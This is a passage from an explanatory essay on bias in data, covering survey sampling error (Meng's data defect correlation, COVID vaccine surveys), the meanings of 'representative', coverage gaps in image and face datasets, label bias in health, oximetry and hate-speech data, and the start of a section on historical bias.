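Here ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between getting into the dataset and giving a particular answer. The middle term shrinks as the dataset covers more of the population and reaches zero when it covers everybody. The last term, σ_G, measures how much people's answers differ, which matters because one reply would be enough if everyone gave the same answer.

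We can check the formula with the tram form. Suppose the town has 10,000 adults, 4,000 of whom want the tram, and that 600 supporters and 300 other people fill in the form. Supporters then make up 67% of the replies but 40% of the adults, an error of 27 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, since f is 0.09, σ_G is 0.49 and ρ is 0.171, and 0.171 × 3.18 × 0.49 ≈ 0.27.

Suppose a survey gets 250,000 respondents in a country of 250 million people, on a question that splits the population evenly, so that σ_G is 0.5. The sampled share f is 0.001, and √(0.999/0.001) is about 31.6. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which equals 0.079 when n is about 40. So the 250,000 answers estimate the split no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 40 people would. Statisticians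 call 40 the survey's *effective sample size*. An analyst who applied the textbook formula to all 250,000 answers would report a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.005 reflects a large skew when almost nobody is in the sample, because correlations have to be small in that case. If one person in a thousand responds, ρ cannot exceed about 0.032, even if every respondent is on the same side. A value of 0.005 means that 1.16 in a thousand people on one side of the question respond, compared with 0.84 in a thousand on the other, so the first group is nearly 40% more likely to respond.

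For the same correlation ρ, a non-random sample compares worse with a random one as the population grows. Random sampling also produces some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 250 million people that is roughly 0.00006, so the survey's correlation of 0.005 makes its error 79 times that of a random sample with the same number of respondents. In a town of 10,000 people, the typical chance correlation is 0.01, so 0.005 would not be unusual. Collecting more data helps surprisingly little. If ρ is 0.05, Meng calculates, a dataset that covers half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, has an effective size of at most 400. He calls this the *Big Data Paradox*: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

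The identity is algebra, so it holds for any sample, provided that the recorded answers are true. But researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. They also need an outside benchmark, such as an election result.

After the 2016 election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large academic survey and voting for Donald Trump. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis with the survey's 2024 edition, which had 60,000 respondents whom a polling firm had matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The matched samples still contained too few Trump voters. The effective sample size was 19 for the 4,222 respondents in Texas and 17 for the 88 in Wyoming. Part of the gap arose because those figures include people who didn't go on to vote. The average correlation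 was −0.0030 among confirmed voters, compared with −0.0044 among all respondents.

Chooi also corrected the 2024 estimates with the average correlation from 2016, which cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. Pollsters had the information for this correction before the election. But it worked because the same people were reluctant to answer both times, which may not be true next time.

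### The dispute over vaccine surveys

In the first half of 2021, three online surveys asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, counted the doses. Statisticians rarely have such a good benchmark. Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues used it to test all three surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

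| Survey | Answers | How people got in | Overestimate of first doses, mid-May 2021 | Range if the CDC count is up to 5% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A standing panel, recruited by post, with internet access for those who lacked it | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

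The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure, which fell within its confidence intervals in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues estimated that its effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10, which was 99.99% smaller than its actual sample size. By May, the Census survey's effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than its actual one.

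Education explains part of the error. In late March, people who had not gone beyond high school made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, because the Facebook weights ignored education. They were also less likely to have had a vaccine dose. But the Census survey, which weighted for education and race, was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence, which neither big survey adjusted for, also played a part. They also weighted one Axios–Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did, and it came out 2 points too high when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. So careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. A smaller sample did not in itself make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed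 the benchmark.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to an earlier draft of this paper, which had put the effective sample size at 20. Both belonged to the Carnegie Mellon University group that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had built it to compare places and to spot changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county. They argued that a steady bias has little effect on either use.

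An official might want to rank states by vaccination rate to send help where vaccination lagged. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree about every pair of states and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. On 27 March the Facebook survey's ranking had a low correlation with the CDC's (0.31 in Bradley and colleagues' final version). But most adults weren't yet eligible for a vaccine, and the states' rates were so close together that they would have been hard to rank with any survey. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples and found that doing as well on that date would have taken nearly 4,000 people, and that even 20,000 would barely have reached 0.5. By early May, when the states' rates differed more, the survey's correlation was about 0.8. A random sample of 20 people couldn't rank 50 states at all, and matching the survey's ranking that summer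 would have taken 15,000 to 20,000.

Little disagreement remains about the numbers. The final version of Bradley and colleagues' paper also gives a correlation of 0.78 for the Facebook survey in May.

Bradley and colleagues found that the data defect correlation rose during the spring, but they noted that it could rise without any change in who responds, so the increase did not necessarily mean the survey was getting worse. Reinhart and Tibshirani built a simple model to show how much this matters. Half the population answers the survey at a rate of 2% and the other half at 0.5%, and people in the first half are always twice as likely to have had a dose. Suppose that early on, 20% of the first half and 10% of the second have had one. The true rate is 15%, and the survey's average is 18%. Later the shares are 80% and 40%, so the true rate is 60% and the survey's average is 72%. The overestimate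 has grown from 3 points to 12, although response rates haven't changed.

The same arithmetic shows how both sides could be right about trends. The survey in the model rises when vaccination rises, so it would reveal a sudden change, but it shows an increase of 54 points when the real increase is 45. Bradley and colleagues had complained about this kind of exaggeration.

Yang and colleagues later measured how much the choice of estimand matters, using the American Facebook data from February to May 2021.

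| Estimand | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Share of adults with a first dose | 15 |
| Change in that share from one week to the next | 10,113 |
| Difference between women and men | 1,999 |

Errors that are similar in two weeks, or in two groups, mostly cancel when an analyst subtracts one figure from the other. The pattern was the same in India, with a median of 2 for the overall share and 1,922 for the weekly change. This largely supports Reinhart and Tibshirani's view of what their survey was good for, although 10,113 is only about 4% of the answers collected. Bradley and colleagues were right about the estimand they tested, and they had good reason to test it, because the Facebook team had published single-date estimates of vaccination despite advising caution with such estimates.

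The disagreement about misreporting is harder to settle. Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ backwards, from the gap between each survey and the CDC count, so it also includes the effect of false answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have had the vaccine. If only half the population has had it, the calculated ρ will be large even though the sampling was flawless. Sampling errors and false answers can also cancel out, so that a survey with both looks accurate. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes measurement error and treat it as a general index of data quality. It is a reasonable measure of how wrong a survey was, but it doesn't show whether the sampling or the questions need fixing.

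The two large surveys asked people whether they had received a vaccine, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several answers. Unvaccinated people might have found the Axios–Ipsos question easier to answer honestly, because they could still say yes on behalf of a relative. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, and nobody had tested both wordings on the same population. The skewed education figures are direct evidence that the Facebook sample was unrepresentative, but it is uncertain how much of the 17 points came from sampling.

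The problem also affected surveys beyond Facebook and the United States. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the vaccination rate among Germans aged 18 to 59 and found that 29 differed from it by more than chance would explain, with 24 too high and five too low. Most of the underestimates came from surveys that began in the first half of 2021, so an analyst couldn't safely assume even the direction of the error.

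### What "representative" means

Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey that is biased on one variable is not representative as a whole, and that anyone who uses it for something else should explain why the bias doesn't matter there. Reinhart and Tibshirani prefer to ask whether the survey suits a given purpose. Part of the disagreement arises because "representative" has several meanings, which Chasalow and Levy trace through the history of statistics.

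"Representative" can mean *typical*. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, chosen partly for being "as representative as possible" of American life. They had also looked for a town with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Black residents out of their results, but readers still took the book as a portrait of the country.

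A representative sample can mean a *miniature*, a sample with the same proportions as the population. The statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed this to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, and one critic replied that calculation could never replace "the real observation of facts". A miniature can match the population on only a limited number of variables. Matching it on every variable and every combination of variables would require including the whole population.

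It can also describe a *method*. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman suggested that statisticians define a representative way of sampling rather than a representative sample. Such a method gives accurate estimates on average and allows a statement of their precision. By this definition, the lottery was representative even though it happened to draw seven tram supporters out of ten and so failed to produce a miniature. The online form was not a representative method, although it happened to get four and so produced a miniature, at least on that one question.

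In machine learning, people sometimes use "representative" to mean *coverage*, that the data contain enough of every group for a model to work on all of them. This can conflict with making the sample a miniature of the population. Suppose 5% of a population belongs to a minority, and a treatment suits 60% of the majority but only 20% of the minority. The treatment then suits 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58% of the whole population. A researcher can afford to test 1,000 people.

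| Sample | Average estimate for everyone (true value 58%) | Margin of error for everyone | Margin of error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 950 and 50 | 58% | ±3 points | ±11 points |
| Balanced: 500 and 500, simple average | 40% | ±3 points, around the wrong figure | ±3.5 points |
| Balanced: 500 and 500, weighted back to 95% and 5% | 58% | ±4 points | ±3.5 points |

The proportional sample includes only 50 people from the minority, too few to learn much about them, just as the medical dataset has too few pregnant patients. The balanced sample works well for studying each group, but it gives badly wrong estimates for the whole population unless the researcher weights it. Weighting makes the overall estimate about a point less precise, which may be well worth it. It works only if she knows the true proportions and sampled fairly within each group, since a sample of 500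 minority volunteers is no more reliable than any other volunteer sample.

A model can do worse on the minority than the proportional sample's margins of error suggest, because training usually rewards accuracy averaged over all the records. A classifier that is right about 98% of the majority and 60% of the minority has an overall accuracy of 96%, so its builder may not check the results for each group. A larger proportional sample would help by including more people from the minority, such as 1,000 in a sample of 20,000. But the minority would still make up only 5% of the average, so a model too simple to fit both groups would still favour the majority.

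Some authors also call the balanced design "representative". Chasalow and Levy cite the phrase "user-representative sets" for datasets in which each subgroup of users is equally large. They conclude that "representative" can rarely stand alone, and it seems safer to write "proportional" or "balanced" and name the groups.

### Photographs and faces

ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers used for years to train and compare image-recognition programs, shows how incomplete coverage affects a model. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, and most of the rest came from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India, although more than a third of the world's people lived in those two countries. Suresh and Guttag report a 2017 study by Shreya Shankar and colleagues in which a program trained on ImageNet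 did worse on several categories when the photographs came from countries such as Pakistan or India. One category was "bridegroom", and a program that has mostly seen grooms in dark suits has had little chance to learn what other grooms wear.

Whether ImageNet's geography counts as sampling bias depends on the target population. ImageNet was far off as a sample of the world's people or their surroundings, but it may have been much closer as a sample of the photographs that were easy to find online when researchers built it. The same question comes up for text that companies collect from the web. People who trained a program on ImageNet and expected it to work anywhere were treating it as a sample of the world. In 2019 Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested commercial object-recognition services on pictures of household items from many countries and found that they did worse on items from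 poorer homes. Soap, for instance, may be a bar in one kitchen and a pump bottle in another.

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. They showed that most of the people in two standard collections of face pictures had lighter skin, so a program could score well on them while failing on darker-skinned faces. They assembled their own test set from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. All three programs made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women and very few on lighter-skinned men.

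Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately made their test set closer to balanced than to proportional, because they wanted to compare error rates between groups and needed plenty of people in each. Members of parliament from six countries don't represent humanity or any company's customers, so the average accuracy on such a set doesn't describe any real population, but that didn't matter for the comparison.

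The audit did not establish why the programs failed. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data was a plausible explanation, but outsiders couldn't check it because the companies had not published the data. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the three companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, still had large gaps between groups. This suggests that public criticism had an effect and that the gaps were not inevitable, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from better data or from other changes to the programs.

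In 2019, NIST ran a larger test of programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched different people much more often when the faces were African or East Asian than when they were Eastern European. Several programs from Chinese developers did not have this higher error rate for East Asian faces. NIST did not examine the training data or claim to know the cause, but a difference in whose photographs the developers used would explain the pattern well.

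Better coverage also has drawbacks for the people it adds to the data. Chasalow and Levy point out that a company short of data on some group has a reason to collect more, often from people who can't easily refuse, and that a program that recognises them more reliably can also make them easier to watch.

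## Label bias: when the recorded answer is wrong for some groups

Extra records of women didn't help the hiring engineer because collecting more cases cannot correct wrong labels. The hiring data had *label bias*, which means the mismatch between the recorded labels and what they were meant to measure differed systematically between groups.

### A definition and a test of it

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias with a formula. Write Y for the construct, Y′ for the recorded label and G for a person's group. The labels are biased with respect to Y if, for some group g,

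P(Y′ = Y | G = g) ≠ P(Y′ = Y | G ≠ g).

The labels are correct more often for one group than for everyone else. Li and colleagues add that nobody can establish this from the data alone, because whether a label is correct depends on what it is supposed to stand for.

The formula depends on the number of mistakes but not on their direction. To see why direction matters, suppose four recruiters each assess 100 women and 100 men, and half the women and half the men could do the job well.

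| Recruiter | Mistakes | Correct marks (women, men) | Marked suitable (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | In each group, rejects 5 able people and passes 5 unable ones | 90%, 90% | 50%, 50% |
| Boyd | Rejects 10 able women and passes 10 unable men | 90%, 90% | 40%, 60% |
| Cole | Rejects 10 able women and passes 10 unable women | 80%, 100% | 50%, 50% |
| Dunn | Rejects 20 able women | 80%, 100% | 30%, 50% |

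Boyd passes 50% more men than women from two equally able groups, and a model trained on Boyd's marks would learn to do the same. Under the formula, however, these marks have no label bias, because they are correct for 90% of women and 90% of men.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) instead describes label bias by its direction, with recorded labels that are on average less favourable to a disadvantaged group than the true labels would be. This covers Boyd and Dunn but leaves out Cole, whose mistakes about women cancel out in the average even though he turned away ten women who could have done the job.

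An analyst can catch all three by comparing people who have the same true answer. Among applicants who could do the job, Boyd and Cole each pass 80% of the women and all the men, while Dunn passes 60% of the women and all the men. There is label bias if P(Y′ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) depends on g for either value of y. This is close to Li and colleagues' verbal description of label bias as a mismatch that works differently across groups, so their formula is narrower than their description.

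Comparing people who have the same true condition also avoids finding bias where there is none. Suppose a disease affects 50% of men and 10% of women, and a doctor misses one in five cases in both sexes. The doctor's records are then correct for 90% of the men and 98% of the women. They meet the formula's definition of bias, even though a sick man and a sick woman are equally likely to be diagnosed correctly.

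In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) measure the amount and direction of label error separately. They study images in which annotators outline an object, such as a skin lesion. One measure estimates how often labels are wrong in each group, and another estimates whether the outlines are too large or too small. They warn that a value near zero on the second measure can mean either that there are few errors or that opposite errors have cancelled out.

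### Label bias and label noise

Ames's slips are *label noise*, errors that have nothing to do with a person's group. The standard remedy is to ask several annotators and take the majority's answer. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%. But if all nine share a misconception about some group, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. Li and colleagues criticise much of the work on noisy labels for assuming that errors are random, which excludes prejudices shared by a whole society.

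Even random labeling errors can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose annotators flip one label in ten at random. In a group where half the people qualify, half will still be recorded as qualified, but in a group where only 10% qualify, the recorded share will be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The recorded gap between the groups is then 32 points instead of 40, even though the annotators treated everyone alike. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a related result by Gruber and colleagues, that training on error-prone labels can produce systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic.

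Li and colleagues describe three ways label bias gets into data. Dataset builders may record something other than what they care about, an instrument may measure the right thing less accurately for some groups, or the people who assign labels may judge some groups unfairly. These can overlap. A company that uses promotions as a proxy for skill is recording something other than skill, and it also relies on managers' judgments about whom to promote.

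### Health spending as a proxy for health need

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

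The researchers had unusually good access to data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital. They could see the software's inputs, its risk scores and what happened to each patient afterwards. The software scored patients by predicting their medical costs for the coming year, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme.

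At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results than white patients with the same score on laboratory measures such as blood sugar. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 and white patients' care cost $4,995.

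These findings are consistent because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. This compares people with the same true answer, but the label is a dollar amount instead of a yes or no. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Lack of insurance cannot explain it, because all the patients were insured. The cost figures may have been exactly right, and a hospital could have used them to forecast its spending without this problem.

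To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

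| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The new model was better at finding sick patients, though it was worse at predicting who would be expensive. The 26.7% figure is probably a more realistic guide to what a better label can achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance.

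The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They kept the same patients, input features and training process, which is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity.

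A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health, because it includes only conditions that someone has diagnosed. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the study understates the bias. The laboratory results partly guard against this, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

Doctors' own judgment did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme, and they would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

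### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen level by shining light through the skin. It measures the quantity people want, but its errors vary with skin colour. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 hospital study in which oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Engineers have proposed models that predict oximeter readings to adjust ventilators, so the device's errors could end up in the labels.

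The English health service gave people oximeters to use at home during the pandemic. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five of those models on 903 intensive care patients, comparing 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same time. The study measured skin colour directly with a light meter, whereas earlier studies had often used ethnicity as a proxy.

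At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin. Patients at home were told to seek medical help at 94% or below, and even a difference that small can push a reading above that threshold. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the reading was above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

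Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern by skin colour in overall accuracy. All five devices read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Suppose a device reads one point too high at a true level of 91% and one point too low at 98%, and dark skin adds a point to every reading. For dark-skinned patients, the device would then read two points too high at 91% and correctly at 98%. Averaged over all patients, it could look equally accurate for both groups, even though it misses far more of the dark-skinned patients who need help. This is Boyd's pattern in a real instrument, and a device with this fault could pass a test that only counted or averaged errors.

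The international standard for oximeters uses this kind of overall accuracy measure. It requires tests on only ten people and does not specify their skin colour. In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would still allow a difference of 1.5 points between dark and light skin, the largest average gap they found. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has not finalised the draft. The English results come from critically ill people and inexpensive fingertip devices, so the exact error rates may not apply to healthier users or to hospital equipment.

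### Offensive language and African American English

Websites that screen posts for abuse often train their software on examples that annotators have marked as offensive or acceptable. Annotators can misjudge posts written in a dialect they don't know. For example, some words that are insulting from an outsider have other meanings in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. An annotator who sees only the text may not know who is speaking to whom.

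In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained models on widely used datasets of labelled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was written in African American English or by someone who identified as African American.

That difference alone does not prove that the labels were wrong, since one set of tweets could contain more abuse than another. The researchers also ran an experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. The words were the same, so at least some of the original labels must have depended on what the annotators knew about the dialect. The experiment can't show which answer was correct, because some annotators may have understood the tweet better, while others may have become lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

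### How more data can make things worse

Li and colleagues tested what happens when people try to make a model fairer by collecting more data, but the labels are biased. They used *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people label next. Two of the five methods they compared come from fairness research. One favours cases that should reduce the gap between groups, and the other collects more data from whichever group the model currently serves worse.

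They first used American census records from 1994, labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. The researchers imagined a company using income as a proxy for something else, such as the salary people deserve for their skills. To simulate labels for what the company wanted to measure, they changed "no" to "yes" for randomly chosen women until women and men had the same rate of "yes" labels. They trained models on the recorded labels, starting with ten people and adding one at a time up to 200. They then scored every model twice, once against the recorded labels and once against the simulated ones.

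With the method designed to reduce gaps, the model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, and this gap narrowed as data came in. But the model was less accurate for women when judged by the construct, and that gap widened.

A cruder model that answers "no" for every woman shows how this can happen. It agrees with about 90% of the women's recorded labels, because only a tenth of the women earned over $50,000. But if a third of the women deserve a "yes", it is right for only about 67% of them. Suppose it is about 80% accurate for men, whether measured against the recorded labels or the correct ones. The model then looks 10 points more accurate for women than for men on the recorded labels, when it is really 13 points less accurate. An algorithm that looks for the worse-served group and collects more data on it would therefore choose men.

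The researchers found the same pattern with 1,471 tweets. About ten crowd workers had labeled each tweet, and the researchers deliberately kept only the label from whichever worker was most biased against African American English. For the correct answers, they used earlier majority votes by people who had been told to consider context. As the model learned from more tweets, the accuracy gap between dialects seemed to approach zero when measured against the biased labels, but it grew when measured against the majority votes.

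Biased labels also made comparisons between methods misleading. In both datasets, the method that looked fairest by the recorded labels was, or may have been, the least fair by the better labels.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The census construct was invented, the tweet labels were a worst case by design, and the better tweet labels may also contain some bias. Still, the experiments undermine a common defence of a model, that its error rates are similar across groups. If the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, similar error rates may only mean that the model has reproduced that fault.

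### Why it matters whether a model can identify the group

The damage from biased labels also depends on whether a model can tell the groups apart. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested this by adding label bias to five datasets of skin photographs, retina photographs and chest X-rays. They divided the patients by age, sex, race or skin type where those details were available, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. In each combination, they randomly changed 25% of one group's positive cases (people labelled as having a disease) to negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on unaltered labels.

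They also measured *separability*, how easily a model can identify a patient's group from the image. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.64 for sex in retina photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. For race, it was about 0.94 and 0.95 in the two X-ray sets.

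In the pairs with a separability below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, retell the experiment and explain the result with a standard rule of probability:

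p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x).

Here x is the image, y is the label and a is the group. The model's prediction is an average of what it would predict for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group.

If 60% of patients with a certain kind of image have the disease in both groups, the records will show 60% in the accurately labelled group and 0.75 × 60% = 45% in the mislabelled group. A model that can identify the group learns both figures. If it reports disease whenever the probability is above 50%, it will diagnose patients with this kind of image in the accurately labelled group and miss equally sick patients in the mislabelled one.

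If the model can't infer a patient's group from the image and the groups are the same size, it can only use the average, 52.5%. It then diagnoses everyone, and the accurate labels from one group compensate for the errors in the other.

The protection has limits. If the true figure is 55%, the records show 55% for one group and about 41% for the other. These average 48%, so the model misses sick patients in both groups. A check that compares the groups would find no difference because both are harmed equally. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that such checks may not detect label bias when separability is low.

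*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) found that group size matters too. The study used about 192,000 mammograms, grouped by which of three makes of machine took them, and a model could identify the make perfectly. The task was to recognise dense breast tissue. The researchers took one make at a time and relabelled 30% of its patients in the less extreme of two dense categories as not dense.

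When they did this to the smallest group, which made up 2.7% of the images, the model's detection rate for that group fell from 92% to 75%, while the other groups' rates barely changed. When they did it to the largest group, which made up 89% of the images, the result depended on the *validation set*, the separate data developers use to choose how confident a model must be before it answers "dense". The model detected 90% of dense cases in the largest group when the validation labels were accurate, but only 52% when they were biased. With biased validation labels, detection in the two correctly labelled groups also fell by about ten points.

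The researchers had set the cut-off so that 10% of the validation cases labelled "not dense" would be false alarms. Once some dense cases carried that label, correct detections counted as false alarms, and the cut-off had to be stricter to stay within the limit. A small set of carefully checked validation labels could therefore help considerably, even if correcting the training data is too expensive. Both medical experiments added artificial errors to labels that were assumed to be accurate. The mammogram study also divided cases by make of machine rather than by groups of people.

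If a model does more harm when it can identify a group, giving it less information may help. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) applies a similar idea to university admissions, describing applicants by hundreds of specific items about their coursework, grades, work experience and recommendation letters. It also cites earlier work in which removing selected features improved predictions of the true label. The health-spending software shows that removing race alone is not enough, because sick people of different races had different patterns of costs.

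### When annotators disagree

All these definitions compare a recorded label with a correct one. There is a correct answer to how much oxygen is in a patient's blood, but there may not be one to whether a joke is offensive. If annotators disagree because they have different values, it is unclear what an unbiased label would be.

One view is that each case has a right answer, and annotators disagree only because some of them are tired, careless or poorly informed. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that fits this view. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator departs from those answers. It then gives more weight to the reliable annotators, revises the answers and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. This approach makes sense for a question such as whether a scan shows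 a fracture. But if most annotators share a blind spot, the method will treat the few who don't as unreliable.

The opposing view is that disagreement among annotators is information. Li and colleagues note that many tasks have no single gold standard, and that people with the most relevant experience may be scarce among crowd workers. Suppose 20% of the general public find a post offensive, compared with 90% of the group it is about. If 20 of 100 annotators are from that group, 34 call the post offensive. If only five are, about 24 do. The majority label is "not offensive" in both cases, and anyone who receives only that label can't tell that the two groups disagreed.

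The numbers also show that who annotates can matter as much as how well they do it. If the label is meant to measure how offensive the public finds a post, the annotators are a sample of the public and can have sampling bias. If it is meant to measure whether the post hurts the people it is about, most of the annotators have to guess. The same issue arises when companies ask people to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

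*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) put this view into practice by training models to predict each annotator's answer as well as the majority's. A developer can then see where people are likely to disagree.

But the view that disagreement is information, taken too far, would protect the prejudices that the term "label bias" is meant to describe. In a 2018 study that Li and colleagues cite, people with more sexist attitudes were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results. We can learn something about them from their answers, but that is no reason to give those answers equal weight when deciding whether the results are biased. Some disagreement also comes only from carelessness.

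*From Ground Truth to Measurement* takes a position between the two. It treats annotation as a form of measurement, in which each label reflects both a property of the case and the cognitive, social and contextual influences on the person judging it. This suggests ways to separate error from difference of opinion. An annotator who gives a different answer to the same post a week later has probably made a mistake at least once. If annotators each give the same answers both times, but those answers differ by age, politics or dialect, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason.

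Better measurement cannot settle what a label should measure. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* observes that the target is often an underlying quality that people have defined only imperfectly. A website, for example, has to remove a post or leave it up even when people disagree about it. It could follow its written policy, the majority of its users or the people whom the post is about. Once it has chosen a standard, an auditor can check whether the labels depart from that standard more for some groups than for others. More accurate labels would not resolve an objection to the standard itself.

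## Historical bias: accurate data from an unjust world

Some people would call a dataset biased if the world it describes is unjust, even if the dataset covers everyone it should and every label is right. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*. In 2019 they described it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives that people want a model to pass on. In 2021 they wrote instead that it arises when the world "as it is or was" leads to a model with harmful results. Both definitions can apply even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In the 2019 paper, they point out that even a perfect record of crime might reflect a history that left poorer neighbourhoods with more crime.

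An analyst can detect sampling bias and label bias, at least in principle, by comparing the data with the truth. That comparison can't reveal historical bias, because the data are accurate. Calling accurate data biased requires a further standard, about how the world ought to be or what a model ought to do, and people who disagree about the standard will disagree about whether the data are biased.

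### Chief executives and nurses

In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same share of women. They leave the decision to the people with a stake in it, including those the results might harm. They also mention that Google had recently changed its results to show more women.

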